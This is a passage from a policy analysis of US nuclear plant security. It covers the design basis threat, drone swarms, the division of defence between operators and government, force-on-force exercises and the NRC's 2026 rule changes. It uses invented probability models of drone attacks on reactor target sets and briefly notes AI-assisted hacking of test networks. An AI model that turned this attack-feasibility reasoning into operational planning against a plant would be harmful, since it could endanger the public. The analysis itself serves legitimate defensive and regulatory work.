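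The independence assumption means that stopping one drone does not affect the chance of stopping the next. Real defences break this assumption in two ways. The whole system may fail at once, for example because the radar is down for repair. If a defence works perfectly 95% of the time and not at all for the other 5%, the chance that anything gets through is 5% however many drones come, but when it fails, all 20 get through. The defence may also run out of time or ammunition, which is what people usually mean by "overwhelming" it. If it can engage only ten drones before they arrive, at least ten of the 20 will get through every time, even if it stops 95% of those it engages.

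To cause a release of radiation, attackers must disable every item in the target set before the plant's staff can correct the situation. A drone that gets through must still reach one of those items and carry a large enough payload to disable it. In an invented case, a target set has three items in separate places, the attackers divide 20 drones among them as evenly as possible, and each drone that gets through has a one in four chance of disabling its item. At least one item is lost in about 22% of attacks, and all three are lost in about 0.05%, or one attack in 1,900.

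That figure depends on assumptions that might not hold. One fire might disable two items together, or a ground team might disable whatever the drones missed. Still, the figure shows why the NRC's staff could accept that drones will sometimes get through and conclude that they create no significant vulnerability. Heavier payloads, better aim or a combined attack could overturn that conclusion. All of these change as drones improve, which is a reason to repeat the analysis regularly.

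### Fewer people for each drone

The NRC rejected a larger attacking force in 2003 partly because a bigger group is more likely to be discovered while it prepares. This reasoning applies fairly well to piloted drones. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country. President Zelensky said the operation used as many pilots as drones and took more than 18 months to prepare. A terrorist group that needed a pilot for every drone would have to recruit and train many people for an attack of that size.

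Autonomy removes this limit. The last two columns combine the earlier simple model of discovery, in which each member has an independent 5% chance of giving the plot away, with a defence that stops 95% of drones. They show the chance that a group both stays hidden and gets at least one drone through, first with a pilot for every drone and then with three people launching any number of autonomous drones.

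| Drones | At least one gets through | Group with one pilot per drone stays hidden | Both, with one pilot per drone | Both, with three people in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 86% | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 23% | 77% | 18% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 24% | 34% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% | 23% | 55% |
| 40 | 87% | 13% | 11% | 75% |

With a pilot for each drone, the combined chance of staying hidden and succeeding never rises above 25%. Beyond 13 or 14 drones, enlarging the attack lowers that chance, because each extra pilot adds more risk of discovery than the extra drone adds chance of success. The NRC's 2003 argument depends on a limit like this. With three people and autonomous drones, the combined chance keeps rising as drones are added, approaching 86%, the chance that the three people stay hidden.

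The model's numbers are invented, and it understates the attackers' risk of discovery in some ways. Buying twenty drones, obtaining explosives, finding a workshop and making test flights can all attract attention, and three people doing the work of twenty may each take more risks. According to prosecutors, the man arrested in Nashville had planned to act largely alone, and the FBI still found him. Autonomy therefore moves some of the chance of discovery from recruitment to purchases and testing. Police are used to looking for people who talk to each other, so a regulator would need to ask how well they can detect suspicious purchases and test flights.

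The American DBT also assumes that attackers are willing to die, because an armed assault on a guarded plant would probably kill them. Even piloted drones weaken this assumption, since someone flying one from a distance doesn't need to be willing to die. That presumably widens the pool of possible attackers. Guards would also have nobody to confront at the fence.

With drones, the number of attackers no longer determines the size of the attack. In the NRC's statistics on past attacks, three people with 20 drones would count as a group of three, well within the range that plants already prepare for. A regulator that wanted to include drones in the DBT would have to set their number and payload as separate adversary characteristics and support them with separate evidence.

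### Detecting and disabling drones

Sites can detect drones with radar, cameras, microphones, or receivers that pick up the link between a drone and its pilot. Small drones that fly low and slowly are hard to detect with any of these. To stop a drone, defenders can jam its signals, take control of it, catch it in a net, or destroy it with a gun, a laser or another drone.

Radio receivers and jammers are less effective against an autonomous drone that does not use the signal they target. Radar, cameras and physical interception do not depend on that signal. At a nuclear plant, physical interception is risky because the wreckage, the payload or any bullets could land on the site. Jamming can also ground the plant's own inspection drones, as securiosity points out.

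Passive protection avoids most of these difficulties. Bowers suggested, as optional measures, that operators check their defensive positions against drone attack, train staff to notice and report drones, and put nets, grating or wire cages around important equipment. A net works the same way whether or not the drone has a pilot, and needs no special legal authority. Bowers also listed restricted airspace, which helps the police prosecute a careless hobbyist but, like the no-fly zone at Bugey, does not physically stop anyone.

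Active defence is mostly illegal for an American plant. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a crime, and other laws restrict jamming and the interception of communications. Detection equipment that reads the content of a drone's signals can also raise legal problems, though ordinary radar and cameras generally do not. The NRC's 2025 fact sheet says that plant guards have no authority to "interdict or shoot down" drones. For years, Congress reserved that authority for the Departments of Defense and Energy (from 2016) and Homeland Security and Justice (from 2018).

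The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, lets state and local police and prison authorities disable drones that pose a credible threat to places such as critical infrastructure and large public events. Officers must first complete federal training and can use only federally approved equipment. The Act did not give the same power to private guards, who protect nearly all American nuclear plants, so plant operators can detect a drone but must still call someone else to stop it.

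In the incident log, the drones at River Bend were out of sight after four minutes, and four drones over the Millstone plant in Connecticut in August 2025 left in less than five. At Byron in Illinois in March 2026, staff first saw a drone over the plant at about 11:10 pm. Security officers and local police identified two more at 12:08 am, and the flights continued until 1:30 am. Police with the new powers might have been able to intervene at Byron, but at River Bend or Millstone they would have needed trained officers and working equipment at the plant before the drones arrived.

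## Which attacks must the operator stop, and which are left to the government?

Guards at American nuclear plants cannot legally shoot down a drone, and the NRC does not require operators to be able to stop one. Two limits on the DBT help explain this. A 1967 rule excuses operators from designing a plant to withstand attack by an "enemy of the United States". The NRC also excludes from the DBT any attack that a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to defend against.

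### The "enemy of the United States" rule

In early 1966, the utility Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, feared that Cuba might bomb them. He wanted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, to consider that danger over the reactors' expected operating life, from 1970 to 2011. The hearing board let him take part, but in February 1967 it asked the commissioners whether it should consider enemy attack at all. They told it not to and sent it a draft rule that excluded the subject.

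That September, the AEC adopted the rule as section 50.13 of the federal nuclear regulations. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) does not require an applicant for a reactor licence to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by an enemy, "whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007) repeats the exemption for newer kinds of approval, such as early site permits and standard designs.

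Siegel challenged the construction permits and the rule in court and lost. McGowan (1968), in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*, sets out the AEC's reasons for the rule. Nobody could predict accurately how an enemy would attack, and a civilian company could not design a reactor to resist every modern weapon. Defence against enemies was the military's job, and the whole nation shared the risk. Much of the relevant information was secret, and the AEC did not want to discuss the rest at public hearings. McGowan, writing for the court, agreed that Congress had expected applicants to guard against their "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", not to prove in the 1960s that a plant could survive whatever a foreign enemy might have by 1984.

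Siegel was right about at least the timescale. Both Turkey Point reactors are still running, and attackers can now buy technology that nobody at the 1967 hearing could have described.

The rule does not define "enemy". When the commissioners approved the 2003 DBT, they asked the NRC's lawyers for a paper on how to tell whether an attack was characteristic of an enemy. The lawyers told GAO that they had written an analysis, but not as a paper for the commissioners to approve.

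By 2007 the NRC had largely stopped relying on who the attacker was. Some commenters on the new rule asked why al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy, while industry groups argued that any increase in the DBT would conflict with the 1967 rule, section 50.13. The NRC answered that the DBT defines a range of attacks and capabilities, regardless of who the attackers or their sponsors are. An attack can therefore exceed the DBT without coming from an enemy, and the NRC can raise the DBT without breaching the 1967 rule. This was an improvement because guards will rarely know whether a driver is a foreign agent or a local extremist, and a vehicle barrier works equally well against both.

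### What a private guard force can do

The NRC bases its private force test partly on weapons law. Guards generally have access only to weapons that civilians can own, and the NRC considers it unreasonable to set a DBT that a site could meet only with military weapons. The guards have to prevent attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. According to GAO, the commissioners made clear in 2003 that a site does not strictly have to "defeat" the attackers, since that might take offensive tactics that private guards cannot legally use.

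When an attack exceeds the DBT, the NRC expects guards to keep fighting with a "graded reduction in effectiveness" while police and federal agencies bring whatever help they can. Several commenters asked where the operator's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC replied that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and that it preferred operators and agencies to plan together. This approach is sensible for responding to an attack but less useful for deciding years in advance who should buy equipment such as radar.

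The limit on what a guard force can handle can change, because it depends more on what the law lets the force own and do than on whether a private company employs it. In 2005, Congress allowed the NRC to authorise more sophisticated weapons for guards, and the NRC acknowledged in 2007 that better defences for private forces could make a higher DBT reasonable. Contractors' employees guard most of DOE's weapons sites, yet DOE's DBT includes weapons that the NRC's leaves out, and the department has legal power to disable drones.

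### The NRC's argument about aircraft

About 820 of the 919 comments on the 2007 rule included a request that the NRC consider barriers against air attack. Most of these requests were for the "beamhenge", a screen of steel beams and cables that would stand some distance from a plant's important buildings. Commenters also asked for no-fly zones and anti-aircraft weapons at every site.

The NRC rejected all of this. Stopping an aircraft takes weapons such as ground-based missiles, which belong to the armed forces, and several government departments would have to agree to deploy them. Someone would have to confirm that an approaching aircraft was hostile, and a private company would then need permission to fire, all in very little time. A missile could also harm people living nearby. The NRC thought it better to stop hijackers before they took control of an aircraft, and listed the measures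 other agencies had introduced since 2001, including reinforced cockpit doors, more air marshals and better passenger screening. In March 2006 it held an exercise with the military, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to rehearse who would do what in an air attack.

If an aircraft got through, the NRC relied on mitigation, which means limiting the damage afterwards. In February 2002 it ordered operators to work out how they would keep the reactor and spent fuel cool if fire or explosions destroyed a large part of the plant. Inspectors found that the plants' answers differed significantly, so the NRC issued more guidance and, in June 2006, further orders. It also studied a limited number of plants in detail and reported that a large aircraft was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect the public. With these measures in place, it considered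 the beamhenge unnecessary.

### Criteria, costs and gaps

When GAO examined the private force test in 2006, the NRC's commissioners had no agreed criteria for applying it. They had not settled, for example, whether to consider the cost of a defence or what police and federal agencies were already doing about a threat. The NRC objected to detailed criteria, and GAO replied that it wanted only general ones. In 2007 the NRC repeated its objection without addressing what GAO had proposed.

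Other critics suspected that "reasonable" meant "affordable". The law forbids the NRC to weigh cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, and the NRC denied having done so. The evidence is mixed. The paper NRC staff gave the commissioners before the 2003 vote summarised the industry's cost estimates, according to GAO, and one commissioner supported including a weapon because he thought the defence was affordable. The suspicion is most plausible for the number of attackers and for ordinary weapons, since an operator with more money could hire more guards. It is least plausible for aircraft, because an operator cannot legally buy anti-aircraft missiles.

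The most serious objection concerns what happens if no agency accepts the duty. The NRC can leave an attack to the armed forces, but it cannot order them to defend a plant. Some commenters concluded that the federal government should take over plant security altogether. The NRC disagreed, and gave several reasons:

- A study it sent to Congress in 1976 found that federal guards would be no more effective than properly trained private ones.
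- Federal guards and the company's reactor staff would answer to different bosses, which could cause confusion in an emergency.
- The government would need more than 7,000 new employees, over twice the NRC's own staff at the time, and the extra cost could exceed $1 billion a year.
- Police and the National Guard can reinforce a plant from outside when the threat rises, without taking over inside it.

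These are fairly good arguments against putting federal guards at the gates. The gap would largely remain with or without those guards, because a guard with a rifle can't stop an airliner. A written commitment from a named agency to respond within a stated time would do more to close it. The 2006 exercise clarified the agencies' roles, but it did not oblige anyone to have aircraft or missiles ready.

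### Public Citizen v. NRC

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, had already sued the NRC once for revising the DBT without a proper public rulemaking. That case became moot when the NRC agreed to hold one. Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace then challenged the resulting rule because it did not require plants to defend against an air attack like those of September 11. New York State brought its own challenge, and California supported them. Public Citizen argued in its brief that the abilities of private guards should not determine the scope of the DBT at all.

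The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge in *Public Citizen v. NRC* on 24 July 2009. Hall wrote the majority opinion and Thomas dissented in part (Hall and Thomas, 2009). The judges had to decide whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, which is a much easier standard for an agency to meet than showing that it chose the best policy. All three accepted the private force test, but they split two to one over aircraft.

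Hall reasoned that an aeroplane used as a weapon is more like a missile than a truck, because the attackers do not use it to get inside, no crew survives for the guards to fight, and only anti-aircraft weapons can stop it. Since adequate protection allows some risk, the NRC could reasonably rely on other agencies to prevent most such attacks and on mitigation to limit the damage from the rest. Once the NRC had left air attack out of the DBT, it did not have to consider passive protection such as the beamhenge. Hall added that aeroplanes are far fewer than trucks or boats and more closely regulated, and that federal agencies monitor the airspace in a way they cannot monitor every road and river.

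The court in Siegel's case let the AEC ignore enemy attack and sabotage almost entirely. Hall wrote that such broad discretion would not apply today, because the NRC has since made the DBT part of adequate protection and Congress has told the agency what to consider when revising the DBT.

Thomas thought the NRC had failed to explain its decision. Every study in the case record, including some that the NRC had commissioned, found that an aircraft could seriously damage some plants. The NRC relied on newer secret studies with more reassuring results, did not mention the older ones, and did not offer the new ones to the judges even in redacted form. It also had not explained why plants needed barriers against truck bombs but did not even need to consider barriers against airliners. His complaint about the evidence is persuasive because the court had no way to check whether the secret studies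 were better, though they may well have been.

The ruling allowed the NRC to leave air attack out of the DBT but did not require it to. The NRC had not claimed that it lacked the power to include air attack, so it could add drones without contradicting the ruling.

### Does the line still hold?

In 1967, the AEC could treat the most dangerous weapons and enemy governments as much the same problem, because hardly anyone else had bombers or missiles. That assumption is no longer safe, since a rebel group in Syria could probably send 13 armed drones against military bases in 2018, and an AI model took over a hardened test network for $168 in 2026. The table takes the court's reasons for treating aeroplanes differently and applies them to these cheaper means of attack.

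| Reason for leaving aeroplanes to the government | Small drones | AI-assisted hacking |
|---|---|---|
| They are few and closely regulated | Weak. Americans have registered more than 800,000 drones | Weak. Anyone can download an open-weight model |
| Federal agencies monitor the approach | Weak. Small drones fly low and are hard to detect | Weak. The operator runs and monitors the plant's networks |
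| Only military weapons can stop them | Partly true. Guards cannot shoot or jam, but operators can put up nets | False. Operators can isolate, monitor and repair their own systems |
| Guards have nobody to fight | True, unless the drones support a ground assault | True, unless the hacking supports a ground assault |

The table assigns operators more of the defence against drones than the NRC now does. In 1994 the NRC told the industry that a vehicle barrier was much more practical than a defence against missiles, and a net over a transformer is more like a vehicle barrier than a missile defence. Many of the reported drone flights over American plants also ended within minutes, so only equipment already at the site could have helped.

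According to Hall, a threat belongs in the DBT only if private guards can actively engage it, and the NRC considers passive protection only after that. Guards may not shoot at drones, so drones stay out of the DBT. Because of the order of these questions, the NRC then has no duty to consider nets, even though nets need no guards. The NRC could still require nets as a prudent extra rather than as part of adequate protection, which is how it justified the 1994 vehicle barriers.

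The case for public defence has also grown stronger. A group that can afford 20 drones can send them to a substation, a chemical works or a stadium as easily as to a reactor. Police who find the group, or a radar that covers a whole region, protect every possible target, while nets at nuclear plants protect only those plants. The AEC's argument that the nation shares the risk becomes more convincing as the number of possible attackers grows. The NRC's concern about bystanders also applies to defence against drones, because jamming and falling wreckage can affect the neighbours. Nets that stop cheap drones may not stop the heavier ones that a government might supply to a militia.

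The response to the Barakah attack resembled the division of labour that the NRC described in 2007. The armed forces reportedly stopped two of the three drones, and the plant's own generators supplied power after the third caused damage. But the UAE had air defences on duty during a regional war. American operators have backup generators and mitigation plans, though there is no public sign that anyone is ready to shoot down a drone over most of their plants.

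Responsibility for stopping cyber attacks is easier to assign, and it belongs with the operator. The DBT already includes a cyber attack, whatever its source. Section 50.13 might excuse an operator from stopping a foreign government's hackers, but the same network defences have to stop both governments and criminals. AI also makes the two harder to tell apart, because skilled hacking is no longer good evidence that a government is involved. In Booz Allen's laboratory, AI models reached the control network in 16 minutes, which is too little time for a federal team to get to a plant and learn its systems.

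There are still things only the government can do about hackers. American law generally forbids a company to break into an attacker's computers, even to stop an attack in progress. Intelligence agencies may also learn about a new flaw or a planned operation long before an operator could. These are reasons for the government to warn operators and disrupt hacking groups, but the operator still has to defend its own network.

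Dividing the work by who can do each task in time makes more sense than assigning all drone attacks or all hacking to one side. Operators are best placed to detect an attack at the site, protect equipment and recover from damage, while the government is best placed to find attackers beforehand and intercept drones. A DBT could therefore include drones but state that guards need not shoot them down.

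### Countries where the state guards the plants

Several countries rely on public forces. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a specialist armed police force, guards most British civil nuclear sites. In France, the Gendarmerie, a military police force, stations platoons at EDF's power plants. India uses a federal paramilitary force. Japanese private guards do not carry guns, so armed police have been posted at the plants since 2001. Belgium sent soldiers to its nuclear sites in 2016, after terrorist attacks in Paris, and later replaced them with federal police. Canada is closer to the American model, with armed officers who work for the operators.

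A government that uses its own police can give them whatever weapons and legal powers it thinks the threat requires, including weapons a private company may not own. In Britain, the government also sets the DBT and accepts the main responsibility for stopping attacks that exceed it. In the United States, the NRC sets the DBT, but other agencies control the forces that would have to respond to a stronger attack.

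British and French experience gives little support to the NRC's worry about divided command. Both countries have worked this way for well over a decade, and there is no publicly known case in which confusion between police and plant staff endangered a reactor. This is weak evidence, because no armed group has stormed a plant in either country during that time.

State guards alone do not solve the drone problem. In 2018, Greenpeace crashed a drone into a building at France's Bugey nuclear plant, even though the site had gendarmes and a no-fly zone.

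## How is a site's defence judged, and what do the 2026 US rule changes do to that test?

The effectiveness score P(E) depends on assumptions about how fast attackers move and how well guards fight. The NRC checks those assumptions with force-on-force exercises, which are mock attacks by a trained team that may use only the capabilities in the DBT. In April 2026, the NRC decided that operators would run these exercises themselves after 2028. In June, it proposed a rule that would no longer require some plants to keep armed guards. Both changes make an accurate DBT more important.

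### How a mock attack works

A force-on-force inspection has two phases, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025. In the first, inspectors tour the site, note where the guards are positioned, and use a model of the plant to work through possible attacks. With help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they write scenarios aimed at the site's likely weak points. In the second phase, a mock adversary team carries out the scenarios and tries to reach a complete target set and simulate destroying it. Both sides use electronic equipment in place of live fire. The operator must provide two guard forces, one for the exercise and one to keep protecting the plant.

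Until 2026 the NRC rated an exercise effective if the guards carried out their approved plan successfully. It was marginal if they lost some but not all of the equipment in a target set, and ineffective if the plan failed. The result was indeterminate if a fault in the exercise made the outcome impossible to judge.

An effective exercise shows only that the guards can beat the attackers described in the DBT. In the invented example used earlier, the attackers' better tools and rehearsal cut the site's effectiveness from 0.61 to 0.16. Nobody blows up a wall in an exercise, so the organisers must assume how long each breach takes. If the DBT described only the slower team, the mock attackers would have to work at that team's pace, and the site could win for years without anyone discovering that the faster team would beat it.

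### What the exercises have found

Operators used to do much worse. Lyman reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and guards at 27 of those 57 (47%) had failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the operators had strengthened their security before the tests. The NRC cancelled the programme that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, formally objected, other staff backed him, and the NRC restored the programme after the dispute reached the press.

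The industry then proposed that plants test themselves while the NRC watched. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". According to Lyman, the NRC was still on course to adopt the proposal until the September 11, 2001 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. The NRC later shortened the interval between tests from eight years to three, and Congress wrote the three-year interval into law in 2005.

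GAO watched three of the new inspections for its 2006 audit. At one site, some attackers got inside the protected area in all three mock attacks. They reached their targets in two, although it was unclear whether guards had already "shot" them. GAO judged the site's ability to defend itself questionable at best. The operator improved security and satisfied the NRC in a repeat inspection.

GAO also found that a leak about a planned scenario might have helped the guards in one exercise, and that the controllers who follow the participants and enforce the rules varied in their training. In 2004 it had pointed out a conflict of interest in the industry's choice of Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers, because the security company also guarded about half of the plants.

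Recent results are much better. The NRC held 33 exercises in 2025 at 17 power plants and one fuel plant. It rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Between 2018 and 2025 it rated eight exercises ineffective, never more than two in a year. It classed the resulting findings as "Green", its lowest level of significance.

Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5% to 10% of plants a year. The NRC's figures suggest the lower end of that range, if it tested about as many sites in other years as in 2025. Lyman accepts that security has improved significantly since the 1990s, but the public figures don't show how much of the change in the failure rate is due to better defences and how much to changes in the test.

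The exercises are also a small sample. A site that would lose one attack in five has an 80% chance of winning a single exercise and a 64% chance of winning two. If the NRC sees one exercise every three years, it will take 15 years on average to see that site lose.

### The April 2026 overhaul

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to revise its security rules and inspections "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". NRC staff responded in February 2026 with *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), and the commissioners issued their decision, *Staff Requirements* (2026), in early April.

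Until the current round of inspections ends in 2028, the NRC will still conduct one exercise at each site every three years and watch another that the operator runs. Operators can now write the scenario for the NRC's exercise, and the staff expect most or all of them to do so. The NRC will choose the target sets, the direction of attack and the DBT attributes, and must approve the finished scenario. After 2028, it will only watch one exercise, run by the operator. The commissioners told the staff to prepare to move away from mock attackers and laser equipment supplied by the NRC.

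The commissioners chose to have the NRC conduct one exercise in each inspection. The staff had recommended two, because a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one line of attack.

The NRC will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective. The staff argued that pauses and simulated weapons can distort the outcome, and that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that both sides would learn more without the labels (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). He also expected operators to make the scenarios more realistic because "they know their facilities better than we do".

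This is a fair argument for asking operators to help with scenarios but a poor one for dropping the results. Operators would still have to correct weaknesses, and inspectors would check some of the corrections, but a failed exercise would no longer count as a finding in itself. The staff acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would have to change because there would be no formal outcomes to put in it. The public would therefore lose the only regular figure on how often the guards fail.

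The Union of Concerned Scientists mainly objects that future exercises would not be independent. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares them to professional wrestling, because the plant's managers would run both sides of the fight. He also considers the change legally dubious. Under the law, the NRC "shall conduct" security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises, and must mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence them. The NRC could reply that it would still conduct the evaluation even if the operator conducted the exercise, and that the law lets it decide which safeguards against conflicts are necessary.

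NRC staff modelled the operators' new role on emergency drills, in which operators write the scenario and look for their own mistakes. The comparison is weaker for a mock attack because, unlike a drill, it has an opponent and is only useful if the attackers try hard to win. An operator that hires the attackers has a reason to prefer ones who don't try too hard. The NRC could reduce this problem by choosing the attackers itself or by bringing in military advisers. Its staff have until June 2028 to give the commissioners a plan.

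### A limit on how much of the DBT each exercise uses

The staff also plan to limit how many DBT attributes the attackers can use in one exercise, using a scoring system that the industry is developing. DOE already uses a similar system. The staff want scenarios that are hard but reasonable for a private guard force, and they concede that people may think the exercises no longer test the full DBT. They will also stop testing some hard-to-simulate tactics live and assess the risk on paper instead.

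Suppose a DBT has eight attributes and an exercise may use five. If inspectors chose at random, any particular pair, such as an insider and a vehicle bomb, would appear together in 36% of exercises. With one exercise every three years, a site would wait more than eight years on average to face that pair. If the regulator added a ninth attribute without raising the limit, the average wait would grow to almost 11 years.

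The staff want to use intelligence to focus inspectors' choices on the most probable attributes. This makes sense for familiar threats, but it could leave a new capability untested for longer because there will be little intelligence about its use. Adding a capability to the DBT would then have less effect on the exercises than it does now.

### Fewer inspections

The exercises are part of a security inspection programme that the NRC is cutting by about half. The staff estimated that their version would reduce annual inspection time per site from 287 hours to between 149 and 170. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors will spend less time checking separate requirements and more time watching how a plant's security performs.

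Some of the work moves to resident inspectors, who are based at the plant and mostly work on reactor safety. The NRC's *Security Operations* (2026), a procedure in force since July, allots 16 to 24 hours a year to checking daily security and equipment. Lyman objects that resident inspectors are already overworked and have no specialised security training. NRC staff said the inspectors would need a limited amount of such training.

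Computer security inspections will take place every three years instead of every two. They produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. NRC staff think that operators now comply better after a difficult start, and the number of findings did fall in 2025. But they also note that the NRC may learn later about weaknesses that operators don't find themselves. Three years is a long interval for computer security. In 2026, AI models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute went from a first success on a weakly defended network to reliable success on a hardened one in about seven months.

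### The proposed security rule

The NRC's proposed rule of June 2026, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, would change what operators must achieve and how the NRC checks it. In its announcement, the NRC (2026) described the rule as a shift from detailed instructions to performance standards that would suit new reactor designs. Existing operators that comply with the present rules would not have to change anything but could adopt the new options. The NRC expects the rule to save the industry money.

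The public could comment until 27 July, and the executive order required final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on using test data from government reactor projects, as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the order. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final security rule since then.

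The proposal's only change to the public DBT in § 73.1 is to spell "cyberattacks" as one word, so it adds no drones or AI tools to the assumed attacker. It does change what operators must do about that attacker, starting with the goal of their defence.

#### From core damage to radiation dose

At present, an operator's defences must prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent a release that exceeds either of two radiation dose limits. Both are 25 rem (250 millisieverts), a value the NRC takes from its rules on reactor siting and design. One limit applies to a person who spends any two hours at the edge of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the operator controls. The other applies to a person who stays at the outer edge of a surrounding zone with few residents while the whole radioactive cloud passes.

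For comparison, the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. Under the siting rules, 25 rem is a reference value for judging designs and is not meant as an acceptable emergency dose to the public.

In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that would release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The dose figures support this. About half of the reactor core melted in that accident, but the NRC estimates that nobody outside the site could have received more than 0.1 rem, 1/250 of the proposed limit.

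The NRC replies that some new reactors have no conventional core to damage, so the old goal makes little sense for them. It also says that existing reactors would meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because an existing operator could instead choose to show that the dose from a damaged core would stay within the limit. The NRC itself seems unsure of the effect, since it asked the public how the change would affect existing plants and whether new ones needed it.

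#### Guards, police and spent fuel

The proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and let each operator work out how many it needs to defend against the DBT. It would also cut tactical drills from four a year to two. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of annually, although the site would still hold one every year. The NRC justifies fewer drills by citing the good record of existing guard forces. New plants have no such record, and the NRC asked for comments on whether they should get the same relief.

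Operators could also rely on police or other armed responders from outside the site. To rely on them completely, an operator would need the commissioners' approval in advance. It would have to offer the responders training, plan for times when they are unavailable, and show that barriers would delay the attackers for long enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists doubts that local police have the training or equipment for such an attack, and thinks other emergencies could delay them.

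Slower help makes a site more vulnerable to attackers with better tools. In the earlier example, guards arrived in 7 minutes and the attackers needed 9, of which 7 went on a wall and a door. If the site relies instead on police who need 25 minutes, the operator must add 18 minutes of barriers to keep the same 2-minute margin. Attackers who get through barriers in half the expected time would then save 12.5 minutes, compared with 3.5 at the guarded site. The police would arrive 10.5 minutes too late, compared with 1.5 minutes for the guards.

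Some spent fuel stores could stop protecting against the DBT. This option would apply to stores with their own protected area, outside any operating reactor's, and to closed plants that have moved all their fuel into dry casks. The NRC argues that robust casks and the lack of a working reactor greatly reduce what saboteurs could achieve. These stores already don't have to intercept and defeat attackers, and some have obtained individual exemptions from other requirements. According to Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026), the NRC wants to spend less work on exemption requests.

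One part of the proposal would tighten protection against theft of moderately enriched nuclear material, including a fuel that many small experimental reactors need. The existing requirements date from 1979, and studies after 2001 identified risks they did not cover. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed this change.

Another provision would let people view safeguards information, which includes plants' security plans, over a computer network. The current rules generally confine it to stand-alone computers, which the NRC considers too restrictive, partly because the DBT focuses on attackers who do not work for a government. That reason has weakened as AI gives these attackers skills that mainly governments used to have. The proposal would still require federal security standards and a locked container for the machines that hold the information.

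### Plants with no achievable target sets

The largest concession depends on the "achievable" target sets described earlier, which are those the attackers in the DBT could destroy to cause a release above the dose limit. An operator would analyse its own plant, including whether it depends on "active measures", and fall into one of three groups. Active measures are anything people must do during an attack, such as checking an alarm, starting a backup pump or fighting.

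| Result of the analysis | What the operator would have to do |
|---|---|
| No achievable target sets, even without active measures | Exempt from the rest of the main physical security rule, including armed response. Rules on computer security, staff screening and sensitive information still apply |
| No achievable target sets, but only with active measures | Follow the rule, with a programme limited to making sure those measures work during an attack |
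| At least one achievable target set | Follow the rule in full |

The NRC expects operators to use the alternatives mainly for new types of reactor. Large existing reactors need cooling after they shut down, so their operators would find it hard to show that active measures are unnecessary.

#### The case for security by design

Security by design means building a plant so that an attack does limited harm, instead of adding fences and guards to a finished plant. A designer might use a small amount of fuel, a fuel that retains its radioactive material at high temperatures, or cooling that works without pumps or power. The proposal would require applicants to consider safety and security together from the start, which the NRC expects to be cheaper and more effective than making changes later.

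The approach is especially attractive when attackers' capabilities are changing quickly. If no possible damage to a reactor could give anyone outside more than the permitted dose, the regulator would not need to predict whether attackers will have drones, AI planning tools or twice the expected number of people. A physical limit on harm also doesn't depend on guards who could be bribed or distracted, or on computer systems that could be hacked.

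The NRC already has one rule of this kind, which requires designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner even though the DBT does not include one. According to Nuclear News (2026), the rule will expire on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it. If it lapses, designers will have less reason to consider attacks outside the DBT just as design-based exemptions become available.

#### How the exemption inherits gaps in the DBT

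A plant can have no achievable target sets for two reasons. Its design may keep the dose below the limit even if attackers destroy everything they target. Or damage to the plant could push the dose over the limit, but the attackers in the DBT lack the means to cause that damage. The exemption covers both cases, although only the first doesn't depend on what the attackers can do.

Suppose a new reactor has two target sets. Losing everything in the first would give a person at the boundary 10 rem. Losing everything in the second would give 40 rem, but one of its items is behind a barrier that the attackers in the DBT cannot get through. Neither set is achievable, so the plant is exempt and employs no armed guards. A tool that can breach the barrier then becomes cheap, but the DBT doesn't include it. Losing the first set would still give only 10 rem. An attack on the second could now cause a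 release well above the limit, but the set would still be classed as unachievable because the operator's analysis covers only what the attackers in the DBT can do.

The same error would do less harm at a guarded plant, because guards who prepared for the wrong attackers may still stop some of those who actually come. At the exempt plant, nobody on site can interrupt the attackers, so P(I) and P(E) are both close to zero unless police arrive in time. A force-on-force exercise would not reveal the problem, even if the plant held one, because the mock attackers could not use the tool either.

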